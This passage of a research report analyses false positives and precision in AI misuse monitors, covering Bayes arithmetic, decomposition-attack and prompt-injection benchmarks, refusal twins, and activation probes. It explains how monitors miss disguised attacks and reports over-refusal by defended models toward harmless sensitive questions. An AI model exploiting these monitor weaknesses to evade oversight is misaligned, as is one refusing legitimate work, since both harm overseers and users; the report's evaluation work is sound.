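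More test data would help, but the provider in the invented service would need about 1.25 million labelled benign conversations just to make the typical error in its estimated false-positive rate as small as the signal. It would also have to be sure that all of them were benign and that the monitor errs on them as often as on current traffic, because the correction assumes constant error rates. A monitor that rarely errs on recipes may err often on the questions students ask during exam season.

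Missed cases distort the estimate in the other direction, making a problem look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked multi-turn transaction agents for defects and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one test, and the researchers conclude that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge can't be used to tell how common the defects are. They also calculate that if such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true rate might be 29–56%, but they call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they measured recall and flags in different units.

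Recall is especially uncertain for misuse because attackers try to avoid detection. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark does not show how well a monitor would hold up against an intentional adversary. A provider that measures 90% recall on known attacks may be catching a much smaller share of the attacks it receives.

Random sampling avoids the monitor's errors, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 a reviewer would have to read 100,000 conversations to find about ten cases of misuse. The reviewer would also face the same doubts about intent that Anthropic did with the scientists. The calculations that follow therefore assume a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and the important question is how much the conclusions change if that assumption is wrong.

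### From base rate to precision

Bayes' rule turns the three numbers into the precision of a flag:

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are misuse and get flagged. The denominator is the share flagged for any reason, which is the flag rate *p* from before.

In the invented service, recall of 90% yields 90 correct flags whatever the false-positive rate. What varies is the number of benign conversations that the monitor flags along with them:

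- At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 9,999 benign conversations. About 0.9% of its flags are right, or one in 112.
- At 0.05%, it flags 500 benign conversations, and precision rises to about 15%.
- For precision to reach 50%, the monitor may flag only 90 of the 999,900 benign conversations, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

Better recall would barely help. A monitor that caught all 100 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 1%. The base rate matters as much as the false-positive rate, as the precision of a monitor with 90% recall shows:

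| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

Moving one step down the table has almost the same effect as moving one step left. If misuse is ten times rarer than a provider assumed, its monitor must wrongly flag a tenth as many benign users for its flags to be equally trustworthy.

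By the same arithmetic, the phrase-matching monitor's precision would fall from 81.5% on its test set to 0.75% on a service where one conversation in 10,000 was an attack. Pramod and colleagues leave out F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful conversations, and misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks. They instead report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, which allows a fair comparison of monitors, but a ban would require a much lower rate. Their best recall on decomposition attacks in the main comparison was 95.6%, and on that hypothetical service more than 99.9% of such a monitor's flags would be wrong.

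*SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), deals with the problem by also calculating precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. To be conservative, it uses the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false-positive rate. Otherwise, a test with no false positives would imply 100% precision at any base rate. By a common rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* benign cases could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 3/*n*. A detector with no false positives on 2,000 benign conversations could therefore have a true rate of 0.15%, at which only about 6% of flags in the invented service would be correct. To show a rate of 0.009% or lower, a provider would need a test with no false positives on more than 33,000 benign conversations.

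Even if a monitor's error rates are secret, its published flag rate also limits how precise it can be. Correct flags cannot outnumber cases of misuse, so precision can be no higher than the base rate divided by the flag rate. If safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions and 1 session in 10,000 was misuse, at most one flag in 500 could be correct. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% for Fable 5 is an upper limit and includes dual-use material that the company blocks on purpose, so this calculation does not measure how accurate its classifiers are. It does suggest that a person whose question triggers such a safeguard is very unlikely to be an attacker.

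### The argument in intrusion detection

The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that raises an alarm when it detects a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. In his introductory example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

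Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 came from a break-in. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that such a system is limited by how well it can suppress false alarms.

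He then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been correct. A few came close to the required rate, but in limited tests that might not reflect ordinary use. He suspected, for example, that one large evaluation had used such similar background traffic for training and testing that the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar innocent behaviour. Tests today that use conversations about cooking and travel as their benign examples may have the same problem.

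Axelsson's argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false, although nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. Someone who expects every alarm to be false may dismiss a real one, and Axelsson repeats an old security warning that intruders can take advantage of staff who have grown used to false alarms.

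Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions, that he treated all intrusions as one kind of event, and that he did not know what rate of false alarms an operator would tolerate. He also wrote that as much work remained to prove that detectors could not meet his standard as to show that they could. The formula applies unchanged to chatbots, but his figure of 1 in 100,000 does not, because it depends on how he counted events and how many attacks he assumed.

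A public example of the same effect is the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police used face recognition on about 170,000 fans. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches with persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong. The software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd, yet 93% of its flags were false.

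### How errors build up over a conversation

All of these calculations need a false-positive rate per conversation, while many monitors make a decision after every turn. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of benign turns and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a 30-turn benign conversation at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

If every conversation in the invented service had 30 turns, the monitor would wrongly flag about 29,600 conversations. Even if it caught 90% of real misuse, only 0.3% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one benign turn in 330,000.

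The 3% figure is a worst case because false flags tend to cluster in the same conversations. If the monitor wrongly flagged the same few conversations at every turn, the rate per conversation would stay at 0.1%. The real rate should lie between the two, and a provider can only measure it by counting whole conversations.

Correct flags accumulate too. A monitor with only a 10% chance of noticing an attack at any one turn would notice it within 30 turns about 96% of the time, again assuming independence. Checking every turn can therefore be worthwhile, provided that the provider calculates both recall and the false-positive rate for the whole conversation. Reporting recall per conversation but false positives per turn makes a monitor look better than it is. Both correct and false flags continue to accumulate over the lifetime of an account.

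### The ceiling that look-alikes set

Benign look-alikes limit how far a better monitor can lower the false-positive rate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 benign conversations in the invented service can't be distinguished from an attack by anything in the transcript. The service then has about 1,000 look-alikes and 100 attacks. A monitor that scores only the transcript has to treat both groups the same way, so if it flags 90% of the attacks, it will also flag about 90% of the look-alikes. That gives 90 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, a precision of about 9%, even if the monitor makes no mistakes on any other conversation.

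Raising the threshold doesn't change this. If the monitor flagged only half of the attacks, it would also flag half of the look-alikes, and precision would still be 9%. The ceiling on precision depends only on how many look-alikes there are for each attack. To reach 50%, a service would need no more than one look-alike per attack.

Nobody has measured the figure of 1 in 1,000, but it is plausible. Given the shares of writing, research and education in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, any one of these groups could produce that rate on its own if one in every 60 to 100 of its conversations were a look-alike.

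The ceiling rests on the strong assumption that every attack resembles the look-alikes, but many attackers are careless. If 80 of the 100 attacks were blatant, a good monitor could flag only those and have a precision close to 100%. To reach a recall of 90%, it would also have to flag ten of the other 20 attacks, along with about 500 look-alikes, and its precision would fall to about 15%. The provider would therefore have to accept many false positives to catch the careful attackers whom conversation-level monitoring is meant to catch.

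The assumption probably comes closest to being true in biology. In its August update, Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. It also says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Evidence from outside the chat, such as the penetration tester's contract, could raise the ceiling.

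### When a low-precision flag is still worth having

Low precision does not make a monitor useless. Bayes' rule has a simpler form in terms of odds:

odds of misuse after a flag = odds before the flag × (*r* / *f*)

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is an attack by 90. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it multiplies them by 1,800. At the 1% rate, the provider flags 10,089 conversations, including 90 of the 100 attacks. The same number picked at random would include about one attack on average.

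The value of such a flag depends on what the provider does next. If the provider banned every flagged user in the first case, 111 out of every 112 banned users would be innocent. If it had a more capable model reread the flagged conversations instead, that model would process about 1% of traffic, and most benign users would never notice. Scientific American makes the same point about fire alarms, which are mostly false but do little harm compared with the lives they save.

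Research on an unrelated use of monitors supports this reply. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that flags suspected mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning and prompts the model to reconsider. It weighs the errors this fixes against the sound reasoning it disrupts. In some settings, more than 70% of the flags could be wrong and the monitor would still improve results overall. Reconsidering often disrupted the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, so at least 56–59% of the flags had to be right. The less harm a false flag does, the lower the precision a provider can accept. The same reasoning leads to a rule for choosing the threshold based on the harm each kind of error does.

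Axelsson's objection about tired operators is much weaker when a model does the next check, since repeated false alarms don't tire software. The objection applies again once the remaining cases reach human reviewers, so the first automated checks have to remove most of the errors. Suppose a second check keeps all 90 correct flags and clears 99% of the wrong ones. Reviewers would then receive about 190 cases, nearly half of them real, which is why a cascade is appealing. But if 900 of the wrong flags were look-alikes, the second model would be no better than the first at telling them from attacks. Reviewers would receive about 1,080 cases, only 8% of them attacks.

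## How often do monitors of a single conversation flag benign users?

The calculations above assumed round false-positive rates such as 1% and 0.1%, but published tests of monitors that read a conversation's text report rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from which benign conversations the researchers used and how they set the threshold. The lowest rates come from ordinary chat, or from benign conversations that lack the feature the monitor looks for. None of the tests below measured the rate for real students, novelists or security testers.

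### Seventeen monitors on ordinary tasks

Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on the same transcripts. They built the transcripts from DecomposedHarm, a dataset introduced in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, the study that reported the 87% success rate against GPT-4o. They used 582 harmful goals, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 benign tasks with the same structure. The dataset contains only the user's messages, so the researchers had Gemma 4, an open Google model, write the agent's replies, its calls to tools such as web search and email, and the tools' outputs. The benign transcripts average about 28 messages.

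One flag anywhere in a benign transcript counts as a false positive, so the rates apply to whole conversations and already include the errors that build up from turn to turn. For each monitor, the researchers looked for the most sensitive threshold that flagged at most 10% of 525 benign transcripts, and reported the recall there. They also reported the AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign conversation (0.5 is chance). With Gemma as the monitor, the results included these:

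| Monitor | AUC | Recall with at most 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| Reads the full history, rates the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| Reads the full history, rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then rates only those | 0.953 | 93.2% |
| DecomposedHarm prompt without examples | 0.945 | 94.4% |
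| DecomposedHarm prompt with examples of agent tasks | 0.907 | none (flags at least 15%) |
| DecomposedHarm prompt with examples of questions | 0.839 | none (flags at least 31%) |

Reading the conversation history clearly helps monitors catch attacks. But the full-history monitor that caught 95.6% of attacks may have flagged up to 52 of the 525 benign tasks, and a provider could not interrupt one in ten benign conversations. Classifiers trained for safety did no better. Under the same limit on false positives, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the attacks in the main set, or 90% when the researchers gave it their own list of forbidden conduct.

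The researchers chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most monitors had a usable threshold. At 2%, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two kinds of attack had no usable threshold, because a monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 often gives many benign conversations a 10. If 15% of benign conversations get a 10, the provider must either flag at least 15% of them or switch the monitor off, since no threshold separates conversations with identical scores.

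With Gemma, four of the nine DecomposedHarm prompts had this problem, giving the top score to 10% to 31% of the benign tasks. All four contained worked examples of split-up questions or tasks. With Qwen3.6, a model from Alibaba, only two of the four had it. The scoring may also add some false positives, because the researchers count any reply from the monitoring model that contains the word "sorry" as a detection, a rule they took from the original study. A model that declines to rate an unpleasant transcript therefore produces a flag.

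Such a scale can be coarse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated about a quarter of the transcripts, giving each a single whole number. At a threshold of 9, the full-history version flagged 13.7% of the benign tasks. At 10 it flagged none, but it caught only 55% of the attacks. Because there were fewer than 150 benign transcripts, the true false positive rate at 10 could still be 2% or slightly more, by the rule of thumb in the previous section.

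The researchers also chose the thresholds in the table with hindsight, using the same benign tasks on which they measured the errors. They repeated the test with thresholds fixed on 58 other benign tasks, aiming for a 10% false positive rate. The actual rate ranged from 8% to 13% among six monitors running on Gemma. On Qwen3.6, the monitor that rates quotes had a rate of 1.3%, but its recall fell to 54%.

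### Harmful text in a harmless conversation

A second part of the benchmark, on prompt injection, is closer to the problem of benign users whose conversations look bad. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Pramod and colleagues took 947 recorded conversations in which a user had asked for something ordinary and the agent came across such an instruction. In the benign versions, the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, so the transcript contains a malicious request even though neither the user nor the agent did anything wrong.

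The full-history monitor that rates the content of the conversation hardly distinguished these benign conversations from successful attacks. With Gemma, its AUC was 0.521, and even at its strictest threshold it flagged 63% of the benign conversations. The minimum rates for five other models running the same monitor ranged from 11% to 29%. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate only what the agent did, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit, and its AUC on decomposition attacks fell by less than 0.01.

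The same would probably happen to someone who pastes in a phishing email and asks whether it is genuine, or to a moderator who asks a chatbot to sort abusive messages. A monitor that rates what the chatbot does with the text is less likely to flag them. It helps less when the answers themselves could cause harm, as with the pharmacology student and the scholar, because the chatbot's replies are nearly the same for an innocent user and an attacker.

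### How the researchers score early flags

DecomposedHarm's scoring gives credit for any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged the opening question of every attack would get a perfect score. Pramod and colleagues use the stricter rule from the first section, which gives no credit for flags before the agent's first harmful step. Under that rule, with the threshold fixed in advance, the full-history monitor on Gemma flagged 88.8% of the attacks too early and 3.8% at the right time.

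Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which places the first harmful step in the agent's reply, while the monitor often flags the user's request one message earlier. Allowing one message of leeway raises the share of well-timed flags to 17.3%, but most flags are still early.

The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors to see what had triggered them. Two were on steps that were already harmful but had been labeled too late. One was plainly a mistake, since the agent had only read its operator's own mailbox. The other 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, searching for a target's credentials or profiling a private person from public pages.

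The researchers don't count flags on preparation as monitor errors, which seems fair for attacks. But innocent people make similar preparations. A security trainer drafts phishing messages for a staff exercise, and a journalist profiles people from public records. A monitor that reacts to preparation will tend to flag them too. The benchmark's false-positive rate probably wouldn't reflect such flags, because its benign tasks are ordinary ones.

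### How the researchers score refusals

The refusal twins described in the first section test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. Pramod and colleagues made three twins from each of 548 attacks. In one, the agent refuses at the first harmful step. In another, it refuses only at the final step, after helping with some of the earlier steps, and in the third it refuses somewhere in between. Flags before the first harmful step always count as false positives, while flags between that step and the refusal count as correct because the agent has already done something harmful.

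With Gemma rating the agent's actions, the monitor flagged 46.9% of the twins that refused at the first harmful step and 82.7% of those that refused at the last. The additional flags were all on harmful steps the agent had taken, so the false-positive rate was 46.9% in both cases. The same threshold had kept flags on ordinary tasks to 10% or less, so the rate on ordinary tasks did not hold for conversations that sounded worse, even where the agent had not yet done any harm.

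On nine of the ten models that ran it, the full-history monitor that rates content flagged 82–99% of the twins that refused at the first harmful step. It usually rated the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. The refusals name the concern, for instance that the requests appear to enable fraud, and this seems to count as evidence of fraud in the monitor's rating. On Gemma, the refusal made little difference because 88% of the twins had already been flagged.

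This could hurt benign users whom a chatbot refuses by mistake. If the chatbot tells the novelist that his question about the stalker might enable harassment, the transcript will include that refusal, and a monitor that rates content may raise his score because of it. The experiment does not test this directly, since all of its twins began as attacks.

### Benign twins of the same length and topic

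Mishra and colleagues compared attacks with benign conversations on the same topics. They trained detectors on 720 conversations from CRA-Bench, the benchmark described earlier, and set each detector's threshold on another 240, aiming to catch 90% of attacks. They then tested the detectors on a further 240 conversations, half of them benign.

| Detector | AUC | Benign twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
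| Weighted sum of drift, accumulation and declining refusals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Drift over a sliding window | 0.538 | 79.2% |
| Simple network fed the highest value of each signal | 0.787 | 60.8% |
| CRA-Net, a small network that reads the signals turn by turn | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| CRA-Net, also trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 29.2% |
| CRA-Net given only the drift signal | 1.000 | 100% |
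| GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 0% |

The first three detectors flagged most of the benign conversations. They use signals that an engineer might reasonably try first, but those signals measure features that the benign conversations share. CRA-Net wrongly flagged one of the 120 twins. GPT-4o-mini flagged none, but the researchers treat it as an upper bound because it is slower, costs more and requires sending every transcript to another company.

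The reported 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate runs from 0% to 0% because it comes from resampling 120 results that contain no false positives. The rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 2.5%. That limit applies only to these twins, whose answers don't accumulate as the pharmacology student's would.

The version of CRA-Net that ignores attack types shows how an average can mislead. It perfectly separated attacks from their benign twins when the attacks wore down refusals or collected facts about a target. In the third family, attacks that split up a request, its AUC was 0.534, barely better than chance. Its false positives probably fell mostly on the benign twins in that family, which the conversations of students and researchers resemble most.

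Detection looked so easy on CoSafe, the older dataset, because counting turns is enough to identify every attack in it. A threshold learned there could fail badly in real use, since a detector that had learned to count turns would flag every benign conversation of three or more turns.

Mishra and colleagues also penalised CRA-Net during training if its internal state revealed how far into the conversation it was. Without this penalty, it flagged 45% of the benign twins instead of 0.8%. Every CRA-Bench conversation has the same number of user turns, so the network must have picked up some shortcut other than turn count.

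The researchers then collected 1,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, removed those with unsafe keywords, and set the threshold to flag at most 1% of the rest. At that threshold, CRA-Net trained to ignore attack types still caught every attack in the test set of an extended version of the benchmark, and they recommend this setting for deployment. However, the 1% rate applies to ordinary chat, and the filter will have removed many of the innocent conversations about drugs, weapons or hacking that a monitor is most likely to get wrong. An earlier version of CRA-Net flagged 29% of the benign twins. The two figures can't be compared exactly because the thresholds and training data differ, but the gap suggests that the choice of benign conversations matters a lot.

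Another test used 750 human-written attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats with the same number of turns. An older version of Llama Guard had separated attacks from benign conversations almost perfectly on the synthetic benchmark, but its AUC fell to 0.695 on this test. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached 0.919, and Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, reached 0.997. Good results on synthetic data carried over to the human-written attacks for some detectors but not others.

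### Unnecessary refusals by a model that judges the conversation itself

Miah and colleagues tested a defence that is part of the answering model, so a false positive here is a benign request that gets less than a full answer. They measured false positives on prompts that sound dangerous but are not, 2,077 from PHTest and 250 from XSTest.

Before the new defensive training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fully answered 93.2% of the harmless prompts in PHTest and 92.8% of those in XSTest. After it, the model fully answered 93.0% and 93.6%. The training cut the average success rate of attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%.

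Other defences did worse. STAIR, which also has the model reason about safety before answering, stopped attacks best among the competing defences, but it fully answered only 44.1% of the PHTest prompts. A simple safety reminder added to the conversation gave 59.4%. A version of Llama Guard reached 88.6%, about five points below the undefended model. The undefended model itself failed to fully answer about 7% of the harmless prompts, so each defence is best judged against that baseline.

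All of these prompts are single messages. The main evidence on longer benign conversations is that the trained model found manipulation cues in almost none of them at any turn, compared with 85% of attack conversations by the seventh turn. Miah and colleagues conclude that the cues reflect manipulation and not sensitive topics. That doesn't follow if the benign conversations avoided sensitive topics, as those in the training data did.

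The training also favours caution in close cases. The model rates risk from 1 to 5, and the penalty for a rating one point too low is twice the penalty for a rating one point too high. A sensitive but harmless conversation should get a 2 and a full answer. If the model rates it 3, the model receives the smaller penalty and the user gets only general information. This is reasonable when a missed attack is worse than a vague answer, but it leaves some people with sensitive, legitimate questions without a full answer.

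### Why AUC and F1 hide the problem

Many papers lead with AUC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But a provider has to choose a threshold, and two monitors with almost the same AUC can then perform very differently. In the test by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that read only the current message had an AUC of 0.904, and the DecomposedHarm prompt with examples of agent tasks had 0.907. The first caught 78% of attacks within the 10% limit on false positives, while the second could not get its false-positive rate below 15%.

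AUC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range below 1%, where a provider would want to operate, makes up only a hundredth of that average. If 99% of benign conversations score below every attack and the other 1%, the look-alikes, score above every attack, the AUC is 0.99, which most papers would call excellent. But any threshold that catches one attack also flags all the look-alikes. On the hypothetical service with a million conversations, that means about 10,000 wrong flags for at most 100 correct ones.

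AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. With the drift signal alone, CRA-Net ranked every attack above every benign twin, for an AUC of 1.000, yet it flagged all the twins. Its scores all fell in a narrow band near the maximum, above the threshold chosen on the validation conversations. A higher threshold would have separated the two groups, but a provider that looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem.

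F1 has the weakness mentioned in the previous section, that it changes with the share of attacks in the test set. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor with 95.6% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, tested on 582 attacks and 583 benign conversations, would flag about 556 of the attacks and 58 of the benign conversations. That gives a precision of about 91% and an F1 of 0.93. If only one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, has a precision of about 0.1% and an F1 of 0.002.

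Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason. They also warn against treating high AUCs as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

### Ordinary chat and look-alikes

The false-positive rates in these studies are hard to compare because each benign test set asks something different of the monitor.

| Benign test set | What it contains | Benign cases flagged or not fully answered |
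|---|---|---|
| DecomposedHarm tasks, Pramod and colleagues | Ordinary multi-step tasks | At most 10%, by choice of threshold |
| Ignored injections, Pramod and colleagues | Ordinary tasks that contain a malicious instruction | At least 63% when Gemma rates the content, at most 10% when it rates the agent's actions |
| CRA-Bench twins, Mishra and colleagues | Same topic and length as the attacks, but the answers don't accumulate | 0–100%, depending on the detector |
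| ShareGPT, Mishra and colleagues | Real chats without unsafe keywords | At most 1%, by choice of threshold |
| PHTest and XSTest, Miah and colleagues | Single harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 7.0% and 6.4% |

ShareGPT consists of ordinary chats. The benign DecomposedHarm tasks are slightly harder to classify because some begin like their harmful counterparts. Pramod and colleagues also disguised attacks by splicing in benign requests, and 94 of the 582 mixed conversations ended up with nearly identical benign and attack requests side by side. The splicing made the attacks harder to detect, but the benign tasks used for comparison stayed the same.

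The CRA-Bench twins resemble their counterparts only in topic and length. PHTest and XSTest cover the right kind of subject but without a surrounding conversation. The injected instructions are harmful text that the user didn't write, placed in an innocent conversation. None of the five sets contains the case described in the earlier examples, in which a benign person's own questions move step by step towards sensitive detail and the answers accumulate.

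Most of the data are also synthetic. A single Gemma model wrote the agent's side of every DecomposedHarm transcript and simulated its tools, and language models labelled where the harm began. A model from another company relabelled 40 of the attacks and chose exactly the same message in 27. The CRA-Bench conversations come from templates and paraphrases of them. ShareGPT is the main source of real conversations, but nobody asked its users about their intentions.

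Testing on more ordinary chat would not solve this, because look-alikes are rare. If one benign conversation in 1,000 is a look-alike, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 50% of look-alikes, its overall false-positive rate is 0.15%. That seems very good, but a student whose revision resembles an attack has a 50% chance of being flagged. A random sample of 1,000 benign chats would contain about one such conversation, and a keyword filter would probably remove it.

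## Do probes on a model's activations raise fewer false positives?

The monitors in the previous section read the text of a conversation. A probe instead reads activations, the numbers that the answering model computes while it processes that text. A probe might flag fewer of the students and security testers whose words look bad, if these numbers reflect what a user is after better than the words do. So far the evidence for this is weak. Probes need far less compute than text monitors and catch some kinds of attack about as well, but they still flag many harmless conversations about dangerous subjects.

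### How a linear probe scores a conversation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. These depend on the token and all the text before it, so the word "toxin" gets different activations in a question about food safety than in a request for a poison.

A linear probe has one weight for each activation, plus a constant. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. Suppose a token has only three activations, 2, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, −0.5 and 2, and the constant is −1. The token's score is then

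(1 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) − 1 = 1.5

A positive score is evidence of harm and a negative score is evidence against it. Researchers find the weights by training on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless.

Real probes use many more activations but add little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

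A long conversation produces thousands of token scores, and the provider needs one number to compare with its threshold. Combining the scores is called pooling. Suppose a harmless question has eight tokens that score −2, −1, −2, 3, −1, −2, −1 and −2, where the 3 belongs to the name of a poison. Three common methods give different results:

- Mean pooling averages all the scores, which gives −1.
- Maximum pooling keeps the highest score, which is 3.
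- A moving average updates a running score after each token, *E*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*E*ₜ₋₁, where *z*ₜ is the new token's score and α sets how much it counts. With α = 0.5 and a start at 0, the running score reaches 0.75 at the poison's name and then drops below zero again. Its highest value, 0.75, is what the provider compares with the threshold.

At a threshold of 2, only maximum pooling would flag this question.

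### Why maximum pooling flags more long conversations

Under maximum pooling, every token is another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose that any 100 tokens of benign conversation have a 0.1% chance of containing a score above the threshold, and that each stretch of 100 tokens is independent of the others. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has ten such stretches, so the chance of a false flag is

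1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 9.5%, and at 100,000 tokens about 63%. High scores cluster in conversations on certain subjects, so the chance probably rises more slowly than these figures suggest, as it does for monitors that decide after every turn.

Mean pooling has the opposite weakness. If 100 harmful tokens in a conversation score 4 each and 9,900 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.95, and the probe misses the attack.

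In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how often probes for cyberattacks missed attacks in long prompts and flagged benign ones. The long benign prompts were coding requests that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling flagged 0.5% of these but missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts. A linear probe trained in the same way, but scored by the peak of a moving average, missed under 2% of those attacks and flagged 13.6% of the long benign prompts. Both flagged about 1% of short ordinary prompts. The highest false positive rate on long prompts came from a probe with maximum pooling, which flagged 82% of them and 1.1% of the short ones.

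Kramár and colleagues chose a probe for further tests that takes a weighted average of the scores over every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a flag. The probe flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks.

Pooling also affects people who use technical vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026, some of them at Anthropic) attributes false alarms in biology and chemistry to training methods that work much like maximum pooling, because a few sensitive terms can then decide the result. These false alarms persisted even though earlier probes had trained on plenty of harmless specialist text. The researchers therefore averaged the eight highest-scoring stretches of 16 tokens each and, during training, penalized harmless examples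 whose suspicious passages had very uneven scores. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, recall rose by about 36% relative to strong existing probes.

Their probe still does worse on professional conversations full of specialist terms, especially long ones with many turns. A sustained technical discussion can raise the score in many places, much as planning an attack would, so the error there no longer depends on one alarming word. The probe would probably have this problem with the pharmacology student and the scholar of false news.

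### Does a probe detect intent or topic?

The best evidence that probes respond to more than wording comes from an experiment with ciphers by He and colleagues. They applied a probe trained on plain text to harmful messages in simple codes, such as swapped neighbouring letters. When the model could not read a code, the probe did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6. After the researchers trained the model to read the codes, the same probe reached an AUC of up to 0.99 without retraining. The probe must therefore respond to some aspect of the text's meaning. But decoding a message reveals both its topic and its purpose, so the result doesn't show which of the two the probe detects.

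Benign users whose transcripts look like those of harmful users limit a probe's precision no matter how well it is trained, because the model computes its activations from the same transcript that a text monitor reads. A probe could still do better than a text monitor if it made better use of small differences between transcripts.

Whether a probe raises fewer false positives than a text monitor depends on its training examples. If the harmful and harmless examples differ in topic, a probe can learn to detect only the topic, just as a text monitor can. A fair test therefore needs benign examples on the same topic as the harmful ones.

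Schwarz (2026) ran such a test on five open models in *The Entanglement Wall*. Schwarz trained each probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, took its maximum score over tokens, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for help with harm and the other for help with legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after a break-in.

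On broad test data, the probes had AUCs of at least 0.996, and they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which only sound dangerous. On the 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, at the same thresholds, they caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged none of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts but 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs, so testing it only on XSTest would have made it look safe to use.

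In 83–93% of pairs, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner. But some topics raised both scores so much that a harmless request on one topic outscored a harmful request on another, and a provider has to use one threshold for all topics. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the false positive and false negative rates was still 23–33%. Other kinds of probe, trained on the same broad data, flagged 0–21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

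Training on the pairs worked much better. Probes on three of the models reached AUCs of 0.98 or more on unseen pairs, so activations contain information that separates the two kinds of request. However, a simple model that counted words and two-word phrases, trained on the same pairs, reached 0.955, and adding activations to such text-based models did not measurably improve them. This suggests that the choice of training examples mattered more than access to the model's internals. All of Schwarz's requests were single synthetic messages, so the results don't cover conversations.

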